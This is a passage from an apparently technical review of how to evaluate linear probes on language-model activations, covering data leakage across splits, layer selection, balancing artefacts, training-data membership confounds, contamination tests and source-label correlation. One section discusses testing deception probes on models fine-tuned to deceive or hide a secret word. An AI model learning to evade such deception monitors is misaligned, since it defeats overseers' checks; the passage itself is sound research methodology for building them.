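The largest gain for these two detectors was 13.3 points, with HARP on NQ-Open. For this model, the gain was smallest on TriviaQA, which is by far the largest of the four datasets, with 9,960 questions. But a larger dataset did not reliably mean a smaller gain. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the gain on TriviaQA was about the same as on TruthfulQA, which has only 817 questions.

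The makeup of the test set may explain part of the gain. Sharma and colleagues added to the test set all the answers to questions that the model never got right. These answers are all wrong, and their questions never appear in training. When the data are split by answer, almost every other test question does appear in training, so a detector could do well by labelling answers to unfamiliar questions as wrong.

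Sharma and colleagues also report a within-question AUROC, which compares a wrong answer only with correct answers to the same question. A detector that gives all ten answers to a question the same score gets 0.5, however well it identifies difficult questions. This is a useful second measure even after a proper split, because a detector can also identify some new questions as hard.

Training and test examples can also overlap by being about the same person. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, examined ScientistQA, in which a model chooses between two scientists from a short description and several questions concern the same person. The table gives AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's wrong answers on questions where a separate test showed that the model had learned the facts.

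| Method | People kept apart | People shared |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network (MLP) on one activation | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| Keyword perturbation | 0.908 | 0.917 |

The perturbation method blanks out parts of the question, records how the model's preference between the two candidates changes, deletes the most influential part and repeats the process. Its classifier receives 127 numbers, many of which describe these changes. Its gain is smaller, plausibly because these numbers contain less information about who the person is than a full activation does.

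Having the same people in the training and test sets also distorts the comparison between methods. The MLP is 0.143 behind when the sets contain different people, but 0.013 behind when they share people. A researcher using the ordinary split could reasonably have chosen the MLP because it is simpler, then got worse results than expected on new people.

Tong and colleagues caution that the evaluation method changed along with the grouping. The grouped scores come from five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, while the ungrouped scores come from single random splits. Their text also gives 0.730 instead of 0.765 for the grouped MLP, which would make its gain 17.4 points instead of 13.9. So the direction of the effect on Llama is clear, but its exact size is uncertain. The paper's table lists similar gains for Mistral and Qwen models, but Tong and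 colleagues say they did not complete the audit for those models.

### Cases in which grouping changed little

Having related examples in both the training and test sets does not always affect the result. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) fitted probes to detect a wrong intermediate answer in a chain of arithmetic. Each of their 500 base problems had a clean version and corrupted versions, so an ordinary split could put nearly identical texts with opposite labels on different sides. They compared ordinary cross-validation with a version that kept all variants of a base problem together. Across four models, one of which was also tested in its reasoning mode, the two AUROCs differed by at most 0.003, and all the grouped AUROCs were above 0.99.

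The signal is so strong that the content two variants share has little influence on the ranking. Also, 12 template functions generated all 500 problems, so even when the split keeps base problems apart, a test problem's template still occurs many times in training. The result therefore rules out memorised problems as the explanation, but not features common to a template.

In a harder test, Goel and colleagues split the examples by type of error, training on four of the five types and testing on the fifth (for example, answers that were off by one). AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every model and every type. This is better evidence that the probe can detect unfamiliar types of error, though training and testing again used the same templates.

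In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that uses a difference of class averages to separate cases that comply with a regulation from cases that violate it. They kept cases with the same text on the same side of the split, but 68% of the test cases still shared their source rule with a training case. On the test cases with new rules, the probe's AUROC was 0.962, compared with 0.956 on the full test set.

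The same paper reports that deleting the rule from the text barely changes the probe's score. This explains the result, since having seen a rule in training cannot help a probe that does not use it.

These null results rule out one explanation for a high score in two datasets. Other datasets still need the check, because you can't tell from an ungrouped score of 0.95 whether it would drop with grouping.

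### Choosing the layer on the test set

Researchers' decisions can also pass information from the test set to the probe. For example, researchers often fit a probe at every layer, score all the probes on the test set and report the best result. Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which contains any information about the label, and the test set has 100 examples. Each probe's accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the layers were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 60% on average. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real gain is smaller, but not zero.

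Sadhu and colleagues avoid this by dividing each domain's pairs into four parts. They fit the direction on 40%, choose the layer on 20%, set the cutoff on another 20% and use the last 20% once, for the final score. They also put 200 random directions through the same search. These averaged 0.714, which is a higher baseline for their probe's 0.952 than the usual 0.5.

Another solution is to fix the layers in advance. Sharma and colleagues used the same nine layers for both models and all datasets. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, a window of earlier layers would have raised LOTUS's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.894 to 0.916, which suggests how much a researcher can gain by choosing layers after seeing the results.

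A separate validation set does not help if it also has leaks. In Yen's study, a random split by row would have made layer 8 look far worse than a layer with no information. Yen therefore advises against choosing a layer by its accuracy on a leaky split. Even a clean split only identifies the layer that works best on similar data. When all rows from an example were kept on the same side of the split, accuracy was 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28, but on one set of claims from a different task the same probes had AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.98.

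### Scaling and dimension reduction

Researchers often rescale activations before fitting a probe by subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. They may also apply principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces thousands of coordinates with a smaller number of directions along which the data vary most. If they compute the averages, standard deviations or directions from all rows, the test rows affect the inputs the probe is trained on.

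Including test rows when fitting the scaling usually has a small effect, because scaling uses no labels and one row barely changes an average. The effect can be larger for PCA when there are few rows, because a direction may then describe a handful of test texts. It is serious when the researcher selects coordinates by how well they predict the label. With 50 rows, random labels and 4,096 independent coordinates, the best coordinate will have a correlation of about 0.5 with the label by chance. If the 50 rows include the test set, that correlation will be present there too, and the probe will appear to work.

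The remedy is to compute every such quantity from the training rows and apply it unchanged to the test rows. In cross-validation, this means recomputing it for each fold. Tong and colleagues fit all their scaling and PCA this way, and Kirin computes the principal components for two small neural networks from the training pairs only.

### Below-chance scores from exactly balanced data

Balancing a dataset can itself create a relation between the training and test sets, because whichever label is more common in training must be less common in the test set. Suppose a dataset has 50 true and 50 false statements, all unrelated. If a random split puts 42 false and 38 true statements in training, the test set must contain 8 false and 12 true ones.

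A probe that has learned nothing useful may simply predict the more common training label. On a set of 100 statements, 50 with each label, its average accuracy over repeated random splits of 80 and 20 is about 42% rather than 50%. If one statement is left out at a time, the probe is wrong every time, because the remaining 99 always include 50 statements with the opposite label and only 49 with the same label.

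Splitting so that both sides have equal numbers of each label solves that problem, but the same thing can happen with other features. Suppose the dataset has 25 statements for each combination of topic and label.

| | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Geography, false | 21 | 4 |
| Geography, true | 19 | 6 |
| Chemistry, false | 19 | 6 |
| Chemistry, true | 21 | 4 |

Topic and label are unrelated in the full set, and the training and test sets each have equal numbers of true and false statements. But in the training set, geography statements are slightly more often false than true. A probe that classifies every geography statement as false and every chemistry statement as true has 52.5% accuracy in training and 40% in the test. Its test AUROC is also 0.40, so switching from accuracy to AUROC does not remove the effect.

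Commenters on Sam Marks's 2024 post *What's Up with LLMs Representing XORs of Arbitrary Features?* discussed this anti-correlation. An XOR label is positive when exactly one of two features is present. In a balanced dataset, it is unrelated to either feature alone, so a linear probe that finds no XOR signal may fit accidental imbalances in the training set and score below chance on the test set.

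The effect shrinks as the dataset grows. With 10,000 statements and the same proportions, the probe that predicts the more common label averages about 49% accuracy. In a small dataset, the researcher can balance the combinations of label and known features in both the training and test sets, or collect the test set separately. Keeping contrast pairs whole also balances the labels, because each pair contains one example of each label.

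### How to make the split

The right unit for a split depends on what the researcher wants to claim. To claim that a probe detects false statements on new subjects, the researcher has to put all statements about a subject, such as the Danube, on the same side of the split. A claim about new kinds of alteration requires separating the examples by kind, as in the test on unseen error types. To show that the probe works on data collected in another way, the researcher has to hold out a whole dataset rather than split one. With any of these splits, the language model may still have seen the test texts in its own training.

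Each row then needs a group identifier for this unit, and the split assigns whole groups to either training or test. Standard software can do this while keeping the label proportions similar, as Tong and colleagues did for ScientistQA. If a row belongs to two groups, such as a person and a template, both groups have to stay on the same side. With only a few templates, this can link the entire dataset into one group. It is then more practical to run two separate tests, one with new people and one with new templates.

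Researchers need to look for near-duplicates before the split. They can remove differences in capitals and punctuation, look for identical texts and then compare the remaining ones by the words they share. The two Danube sentences share five of seven distinct words, an overlap of 71%. Paraphrases share fewer words, so it helps to compare embeddings as well and read the closest matches.

Within one dataset, it is safest to group near-duplicates rather than delete them, because deletion would remove one member of many contrast pairs and undo the control for topic. Between datasets, the researcher should delete from the training data anything that also occurs in the test data. This applies to successive versions of a dataset too. Sadhu and colleagues' tests include both Aegis 1.0 and Aegis 2.0, and a researcher would need to compare the two versions' texts before treating one as new to a probe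 fitted on the other.

After the split, the researcher should count the groups that appear in both the training and test sets. Kirin recommends reporting this number, which must be zero. The researcher should also compute confidence intervals by resampling whole groups instead of rows. In Yen's data this made almost no difference, because 67 positive examples came from 63 people. With 200 activations from each transcript, intervals based on rows would be far too narrow.

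Finally, the researcher should repeat the analysis with a random split, keeping the model, layer, preprocessing and proportion of training data the same, and report both scores. If the random-split score is higher, the probe has benefited from related rows with similar labels. If it is lower, and especially if it is below 0.5, pairs with opposite labels are a likely cause. Similar scores mean that sharing this unit between the training and test sets made little difference, though sharing another unit, such as the template, may still matter. The researcher should use the grouped score as the estimate for new examples, even when it is lower.

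## Accounting for text the language model was trained on

Keeping related examples on one side of the split means the probe is tested on material it wasn't trained on, but the language model may still have been trained on that material. The probe may then score well by detecting whether the language model was trained on a text.

In the running example, suppose the model has seen these shares of the statements:

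| | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| A (encyclopaedia) | 90% | 0% |
| B (chat) | 0% | 0% |

A probe that detects only membership and gives unseen statements the higher score has an AUROC of 0.95 for falsehood within A, because in 90% of the pairs the true statement is seen and the false one unseen, and in the other 10% the two tie. Splitting A by topic, person or template doesn't change this, because truth and membership are linked in the same way in the training and test sets.

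The AUROC is 0.5 on B, which contains none of the model's training text. A cutoff chosen on A would also classify every statement in B as false, so a researcher comparing the two corpora might wrongly conclude that all the chat users' statements were false.

This matters more when a model's activations differ strongly between text it was trained on and text it wasn't. The clearest evidence of a difference comes from fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller dataset.

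### Fine-tuning in six stages

In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a model's activations show when it learned about something. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with an invented alias such as "sjdhf", so the model couldn't use what it had learned about these people in pretraining. They then divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on each group in turn, for five epochs per group.

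They then asked about each alias in a form that did not occur in the fine-tuning data, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and collected activations before any answer. For each pair of groups, they trained a probe on 80% of the people and tested it on the other 20%. The probe that distinguished the first group from the last was more than 90% accurate. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart, especially the early ones. Nobody appeared in both the training and test sets, but this split could not remove a signal that everyone in a group shared.

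The probe's accuracy was 50% when the model had not been fine-tuned, when all six groups were mixed from the start, and when the probe's labels were shuffled. The result without fine-tuning shows that the probe could not identify the groups from the questions and aliases alone.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also averaged the activations for each group and projected the six averages onto an axis based on the difference between the first and last. The averages lay close to a straight line, in the order of training. This axis helps put the first and last groups at opposite ends, but it does not fix the order of the four between them. An axis based only on the fifth and sixth groups also put all six in order. The pattern appeared in four separate fine-tuning runs with different aliases, and the four lines were roughly parallel.

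A plot of the first two principal components may miss the signal even when a probe can separate two corpora, because the signal lies in directions along which activations vary little. In a two-stage version, the groups overlapped completely in such a plot. The first component accounted for less than 7% of the variance and the first ten together for less than 30%.

Matching the groups on simple statistics did not remove the signal either. Krasheninnikov and colleagues matched them on six properties of the activations, including vector length, and separately on seven properties of the model's output, including its uncertainty. At most of the ten token positions they examined, matching reduced accuracy no more than discarding the same number of examples at random did.

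Training the model on an earlier group again as a seventh stage moved that group's average to the most recent end of the order. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of five also moved its average in that direction, so a group's position reflects how much the model trained on it as well as how recently. After 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together, the probe still distinguished the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy.

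### What this implies about pretraining

Two of these findings suggest that something similar could happen in pretraining. Because the lines from separate runs were roughly parallel, Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the direction already existed in the pretrained model. Repetition was also unnecessary, since the probes did equally well when each stage was a single pass through five times as many different examples.

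But in pretraining, developers normally shuffle the data, so texts about one group of people do not arrive in a block, and the corpus is far larger than in this experiment. The experiments used models with up to 8 billion parameters and did not include training one from scratch.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested whether a probe could identify the training stage in which a specific question occurred, which is the closest test to detecting whether a model was trained on a particular text. Both stages included every person but used different questions. The probe was only about 60% accurate, and the signal vanished after further training on mixed data. At least in this set-up, the activations contained much more information about when the model had learned about a person than about when it had been trained on a particular sentence.

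The effect of training on a text also depends on the training method. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) separates changes specific to training texts from changes that also affect other texts. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts, changed both the information in the activations about whether a text was in the training data and how the model's output reflected that information. Reinforcement learning methods mainly changed how the output reflected it.

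### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can also change the activations for text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material. Some had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes. Others had learned to give risky financial advice or to hide a secret word in a guessing game.

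Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 ordinary texts through each model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, they computed the average difference in the middle layer:

δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

They then translated δ into the words it made most likely. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning subject, depending on the model. They also gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, along with text generated after adding δ to the model's activations. After asking the models five further questions, the agent identified the general subject or aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without access to δ did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

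Their explanation is overfitting. Because all the fine-tuning texts share a subject, the model can predict them better by representing that subject all the time. In support of this, removing the change along δ made three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, and the result for the third was unclear.

Mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 fine-tuning texts and added up to 80,000 pretraining texts. Adding even 4,000 reduced the traces substantially, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5. However, the models also learned the intended false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces disappeared most quickly. Chat training on many subjects left few or no detectable traces in the first place.

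These findings affect how researchers should test deception probes. Specially fine-tuned models are attractive for this purpose because they reliably show the behaviour that the probe is supposed to detect. As a simplification, suppose fine-tuning adds the same δ to every activation. The score of a text then changes from w·x + b to

w·x + b + w·δ

Suppose scores in the original model range from −1 to 1 and w·δ is 3. Every text then scores higher in the fine-tuned model than any text does in the original. If the researcher takes the deceptive replies from the fine-tuned model and the honest ones from the original, the AUROC is 1, even if the replies are identical.

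The researcher should therefore take both honest and deceptive replies from the same fine-tuned model, on the same subjects. Running the same neutral texts through both models gives an estimate of w·δ. A third model, fine-tuned on harmless material in the same format, helps separate the effect of deception training from the effect of fine-tuning in general. Even with these controls, a good result may overstate how well the probe would detect deception in an ordinary model, because narrow fine-tuning can make the signal unusually strong.

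### Trying to read membership from a probe

If a model's activations depend on whether a text was in its training data, a researcher could try to train a probe to detect this. A successful probe would show whether a benchmark had leaked into the training data and help measure the confound. This is a form of membership inference, in which texts from the training data are called members and all others non-members.

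Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, had no access to the training data, so they created members of their own:

1. They collected 100 or 200 texts that the model could not have seen, either because the texts were newer than the model or because ChatGPT had just written them.
2. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on a random half.
3. They trained a logistic regression probe to separate the two halves by the copy's activations.
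4. They applied the probe to the original model.

One of their tests used WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia texts about events. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.698 on Pythia-2.8B, compared with 0.655 for the best method that used only model outputs. They also tested the probe on a model deliberately trained on data that included benchmark questions. Its AUROC was 0.540 for questions that appeared once in that data and 0.519 for questions that appeared twice.

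These results probably differ because WikiMIA takes its members from pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a simple classifier on the words in these texts, without using a language model. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it identified 94.7% of the members in unseen test data, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. The probe by Liu and colleagues reached at most 19.6%, although they used only a version of the benchmark with texts of up to 32 tokens.

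Das and colleagues found similar problems in all eight datasets they examined, including some whose creators had tried to match the dates. One dataset compares scientific papers from February and March 2023, just before and just after a training cutoff. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a label from a conference submission template. Another compares books from the same decades that Project Gutenberg, an online library, added at different times. The later files had slightly different headers. After the headers were removed, a classifier could still use the text to tell the groups apart well above chance.

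Liu and colleagues assigned their probe's training texts to the two halves at random, so the probe is not a simple date classifier. But they chose its layer and learning rate by performance on a fifth of the benchmark, which is split by date. This could have favoured settings that respond to date.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, made a fairer comparison by using Pythia models, whose training corpus, the Pile, is public and has a separate test set from the same sources. They tested five methods based on model outputs, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.6 outside GitHub code. On the Pile as a whole, the best method reached 0.558 for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters.

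They give two main reasons. First, the models passed through a very large corpus only about once, and attacks on other models worked better after more passes. Second, non-members overlap heavily with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia text from the test set also occur in the training set, so the model has already seen much of the text.

Results for GitHub reached 0.717, but the texts themselves may differ. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.79 on GitHub for a classifier that ignores the model, in one comparison on Pile subsets. The same kind of classifier performed at about chance on four other subsets.

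Methods that use more compute do somewhat better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models for comparison and found that attacks on pretrained models can succeed, but the AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

### Braun's protocol

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) tries to correct the probing approach. Its protocol compares a suspect set, such as benchmark questions that may have leaked, with a reference set of questions the model has not seen. The paper is useful here because it gives a reason for each control and reports how one failed, but it is a single-author preprint from August 2026 and its results need independent confirmation.

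The two sets must be exchangeable, meaning that nobody could tell them apart better than chance from the text alone. Braun describes three ways to build such sets.

| Method | Example | Are the sets exchangeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a random half of the questions to the training data | Models deliberately trained on part of a benchmark | Yes, because chance decides the halves |
| Commission new questions that match the old ones | GSM1k, written to match the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K | Approximately, if the match is good |
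| Use the training and held-out parts of one corpus | The Pile | Approximately, but this varies by subset |

To check the sets, Braun trains a classifier on surface features, such as length, punctuation and character sequences, and on word probabilities from an unrelated model. It resembles the source classifier described earlier but doesn't use the language model's activations. Its accuracy was about 0.86 on WikiMIA, so Braun gives no verdict for that benchmark. On two subsets of the Pile, its accuracy was between 0.490 and 0.521.

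The probe reads the activations at the end of the question, before the model processes the answer. A model is more likely to answer a question correctly if it was trained on it, but it may also correctly answer an easy question that it wasn't trained on. A probe that read the answer's activations could therefore detect only that the question is easy for the model.

Braun trains a probe at every layer ℓ to separate the two sets and records its accuracy, A(ℓ). Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from A(ℓ) is an unreliable test for contamination because the result depends on how many features the classifier has. In simulations without contamination, this test gave false alarms in 3% of runs when the classifier had 96 features and in 99% when it had 1,200. The larger classifier was less accurate with the same amount of data, so the probe looked better by comparison.

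The protocol instead combines the layers with weights c(ℓ) that add up to zero:

T = Σ c(ℓ) · A(ℓ)

If three layers have weights −1, 0 and 1 and accuracies 0.52, 0.55 and 0.56, T is 0.04. Subtracting any constant from all three accuracies leaves T unchanged, so the size of the surface classifier no longer matters. T measures whether the sets become easier to separate in deeper layers, as they might if the activations encode whether the model was trained on a question. T cannot detect a membership signal that is equally strong at every layer.

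**A placebo baseline.** Surface differences can also become easier or harder to detect in deeper layers. To estimate this effect, Braun takes half of the reference set and divides it into two groups that differ in a surface feature. The division should make these groups about as easy to separate at the embedding layer, before the model has done any processing, as the suspect and reference sets are. The model has seen neither group, so membership cannot explain how the probe's accuracy P(ℓ) changes from layer to layer. The corrected measure is

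T(adjusted) = Σ c(ℓ) · (A(ℓ) − P(ℓ))

If the placebo accuracies in the example are 0.52, 0.54 and 0.55, they account for 0.03 of the original 0.04, leaving 0.01. In one simulation, this correction reduced false alarms from 72% to 5%. The reference set has to be twice as large as the suspect set because the placebo uses half of it.

**A permutation test.** Braun then shuffles the labels "suspect" and "reference", refits the probes and recalculates the result many times. The p-value is

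p = (1 + number of shuffles with a result at least as large) / (1 + number of shuffles)

Refitting matters because a probe trained on different examples would give a somewhat different result. The protocol uses ridge regression, which can be refit 2,000 times in a few seconds.

### How the correction failed

Braun first applied the protocol to two Pythia models. All four tests on subsets of the Pile were negative. Four more tests used a model whose training data included a random selection of questions from PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks. The random selection made the two sets exchangeable, and the model had certainly seen the suspect questions.

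| Times in training data | Text given to the probe | Original p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |

The original test, which gave an apparently clear detection (p = 0.0075), assumed that the placebo baseline was known exactly. The baseline depends on how the reference set happens to be divided. When Braun repeated the division with eight random seeds, the standard deviation of the baseline was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation results. Including this variation in the test raised the p-value to 0.0745.

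The result was also doubtful because it appeared for questions that occurred seven times but not for those that occurred 50 times, and because its sign reversed for the same questions without the rest of the record.

The test therefore did not detect contamination in any of the audited models, including the one that had seen the questions 50 times, so a negative result is weak evidence that a model has not seen a benchmark. In simulations, the test detected accuracy differences of one to two percentage points 80% of the time, but Braun cannot determine how many repetitions would produce a difference of that size.

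### What to do when training data are open, partly known or secret

Fine-tuning data are the clearest concern for a researcher who wants to detect falsehood. Text that appeared only once in pretraining is hard to detect even with methods designed for it, so a single appearance probably does not explain most of a very high AUROC. The evidence on repeated text is mixed. Duan and colleagues found that membership inference attacks improve with more passes through the data, whereas Braun found nothing after 50 repetitions. Controlling for membership is still worthwhile because well-known encyclopaedia sentences may occur many times.

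**Open training data.** The researcher can search the training corpus for every text in the probing dataset, looking for long shared word sequences as well as exact copies. This search will still miss paraphrases. The researcher can then count the seen and unseen texts under each label, balance them where possible, and report the AUROC separately for seen and unseen texts. In the opening example, this means comparing the false statements in A with the 10% of true ones that the model has not seen.

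Das and colleagues recommend models whose developers drew the training data at random from a larger pool, such as those from the DataComp-LM project. If the developers filtered the data before training, the researcher must apply the same filter to the unseen texts. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for the OLMo 2 models, matches training texts and unseen texts on quality, date and vocabulary. It also includes an unmatched version so researchers can measure how much a method gains from these differences.

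If the developer gives only a cutoff date for the training data, the researcher can collect both true and false statements from after that date, using the same sources and months for both. Using old texts for one label and new texts for the other would confound the label with date, as in WikiMIA.

A researcher with access to the model's weights can also directly measure how training on a statement affects the probe's score. The researcher fine-tunes a copy of the model on a random half of the true statements and a random half of the false ones, then compares the probe's average scores for seen and unseen statements with the same label. The difference shows how much including a statement in the fine-tuning data shifts its score. Inclusion in the pretraining data may have a smaller effect.

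If the training data is secret and there is no reliable cutoff date, the safest choice is to write new texts for both labels. In corpus A, the researcher would reword the true sentences as well as the false ones. The wording would then be equally new for both labels, but the underlying facts may still have appeared in the model's training data. Familiarity with the facts is harder to separate from truth, because true claims tend to appear in training data more often than invented ones.

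Braun describes a test by Oren and colleagues for whether a model was trained on an existing benchmark. Using only the model's output probabilities, the test compares the probability of the questions in their published order with their probability in shuffled orders. If the published order is reliably more probable, the model was probably trained on the benchmark file. The test cannot detect questions that entered the training data one at a time or as paraphrases.

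Benchmark authors could make later checks much easier by holding back a random selection of questions at release, as Braun recommends. Researchers would then have an exchangeable reference set, even for a model whose training data is undisclosed, as long as the held-back questions did not leak.

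## Fitting a direction when label and source are correlated

Balancing the labels across sources can mean discarding most of the texts. The alternative is to keep them all and correct for the link between label and source while fitting the probe. In the earlier example, this would keep all 200 false and 800 true encyclopaedia sentences (A) and all 800 false and 200 true chat statements (B). The correction depends on how the source affects the fitted direction.

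### How provenance enters the direction

Let y be the label (1 for false, 0 for true) and s the source (1 for chat, 0 for encyclopaedia). In a simple model, an activation is

x = base + y·c + s·g + noise

The vector c is the change that accompanies falsehood, and g is the change that accompanies chat. In the difference of class averages, the base cancels, the noise largely averages out, and the direction is

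w = c + (p₊ − p₋)·g

Here p₊ is the share of false statements that come from B, and p₋ is the share of true statements that come from B. If the two shares are equal, g drops out of w, however large it is. If all false statements come from B and all true ones from A, then w = c + g, and more data of the same kind won't separate c from g.

Suppose c and g are at right angles, with lengths 1 and 4. In the example, p₊ is 0.8 and p₋ is 0.2, so w is (1, (0.8 − 0.2) × 4) = (1, 2.4). Its cosine is 0.38 with the concept (falsehood) and 0.92 with the source (chat), so w points mostly towards chat.

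Leaving out the noise and counting the base as zero, the four kinds of statement get these scores:

| Statement | Score along c | Score along w |
|---|---|---|
| True, encyclopaedia | 0 | 0 |
| False, encyclopaedia | 1 | 1 |
| True, chat | 0 | 9.6 |
| False, chat | 1 | 10.6 |

Along w, true chat statements score far above false encyclopaedia sentences. Within each source, false statements still score 1 point higher than true ones, but scores along w also include the noise in the second coordinate. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate, the AUROC within each source is 0.92 along c and 0.71 along w.

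The AUROC on the pooled statements does not show most of this damage. It is 0.87 along w because 64% of the true-false pairs compare a false chat statement with a true encyclopaedia sentence, and w ranks nearly all of those correctly.

### Taking the difference within each source

Within A, the difference between the false and true averages is c. The difference is also c within B, because all chat statements share g, so g cancels. The average of the two differences is therefore c, and the researcher can calculate it without knowing g.

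The cost is a noisier estimate, since the difference in A relies on only 200 false statements and the one in B on only 200 true ones. In this example, the standard error of each coordinate is 25% larger than for the pooled difference. When sources vary in size or balance, the researcher can reduce the noise by weighting each source's difference by

n(false) · n(true) / (n(false) + n(true))

This gives A and B a weight of 160 each. A source with 990 true and 10 false statements would get 9.9, and a source with a single label would get 0. A linear regression of each activation coordinate on the label and the source gives the same result.

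Researchers can also subtract each source's average activation before pooling the data. In the example, the difference between the class averages is then 0.64c, which has the same direction as c.

### What logistic regression does

Logistic regression models the log-odds of "false", which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a statement is false to the probability that it is true. Based on source alone, the odds that a statement is false are 800 to 200 in B and 200 to 800 in A. Source B therefore adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the log-odds, and source A subtracts the same amount. A probe that can identify the source predicts better on this dataset if it includes that shift.

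How much the shift matters depends on how clearly the activations show the concept. Suppose the source can always be read from the activations, and the noise along c has standard deviation σ. The best weight for the concept coordinate is 1/σ². The best weight for the source coordinate is (2 log 4)/4 ≈ 0.69, where the denominator is the length of g. This weight does not depend on σ.

| Noise along c (σ) | Weight on concept | Weight on source | Cosine with c |
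|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

Logistic regression does much better than the pooled difference of averages, whose cosine with c stays at 0.38, when the concept signal is clear, but slightly worse when the signal is noisy. Using the source makes sense on the training data, because when a statement's content is ambiguous, the best guess is "false" for chat and "true" for the encyclopaedia. On a corpus where chat statements are mostly true, guessing "false" for chat is usually wrong.

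The usual penalty on large weights can strengthen the source's influence. Because g is four times as long as c, changing a score by a given amount takes only a quarter as much weight along g, the source direction, as along c.

The researcher can remove the shift by counting each of the 200 false encyclopaedia sentences and 200 true chat statements four times, which makes label and source unrelated in the weighted data. The researcher can also give the probe the source as an extra input during training, with no penalty on that input's weight, and leave the input out when scoring. The extra input can then account for the shift of log 4, so the shift doesn't need to be reflected in w.

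### When falsehood looks different in each source

So far, falsehood has changed the activations in the same way in both sources. To allow for a difference, we can add an interaction term:

x = base + y·c + s·g + y·s·d + noise

The difference between false and true statements is now c in A but c + d in B, so the average is c + d/2. If d is −2c, the average is zero, even though a probe fitted on either source alone could detect falsehood in that source. In less extreme cases, the average depends on which sources the researcher included, and there is no single c to recover.

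Sam Marks's post *What's Up with LLMs Representing XORs of Arbitrary Features?* gives a reason to expect such interactions. Marks took statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could identify the statements that contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not" with near-perfect accuracy, although the model has no obvious use for this combination. With only separate directions for the two words, a probe could reach at most 75%, by accepting any statement that contains at least one of them. After Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe no longer beat 75%, so having thousands of coordinates does not by itself explain the result.

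To see what this means for a falsehood probe, suppose the activations also contain a vector e whenever exactly one of "false" and "from chat" applies. The difference between false and true statements is then c + e in the encyclopaedia and c − e in the chats. A probe fitted only on the encyclopaedia uses c + e, and in the chats it separates the average false statement from the average true one by

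(c + e)·(c − e) = |c|² − |e|²

If c and e are equally long, the separation is zero and the AUROC on chats is 0.5. If e is half as long as c, the separation is 0.75 and the probe still ranks false statements higher. The source never varied in the fitting corpus, so it could not have been correlated with the label there. Balancing the labels doesn't help either. To cancel e, the researcher has to include texts from both sources and average the within-source differences. But no fitting corpus varies all of the many features a language model represents.

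In practice, probes often transfer between datasets, which suggests that vectors such as e are usually short. Marks's data fit this. The two separate features were visible in the first and third principal components, but their combination appeared only in the sixth and later components. A truth probe fitted on "Alice:" statements worked well on "Bob:" statements, but transfer from plain to negated statements was poorer.

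Some commenters on the post doubted how general the result is. One tried something similar with an internal model and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. The probes exceeded 90% on each feature alone but reached at most 75% on the combination, though the commenter had low confidence in this result. Another reported that the small model Pythia-70M beat 75% only in its last layer and at one stage of training.

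A third commenter suggested that the model may represent each feature slightly differently when the other is present, without computing their combination. This could happen, for example, because both features rely on the same attention heads. The difference amounts to a small interaction term d, which a probe could detect if it is consistent.

A researcher can check for an interaction between label and source by calculating the difference between the mean activations for false and true statements in each source, then taking the cosine between these difference vectors. Noise lowers this cosine even if the underlying vectors are identical, so the researcher needs a baseline, such as the cosine between difference vectors from two random halves of one source with similar numbers of each label. If the cosine between sources is much lower than this baseline, fitting separate probes is better than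 averaging the vectors.

### Features that the researcher did not record

Within-source differences remove only the effect of the source that the researcher recorded. If false statements are longer than true ones in both corpora, both differences and their average still include the effect of length.

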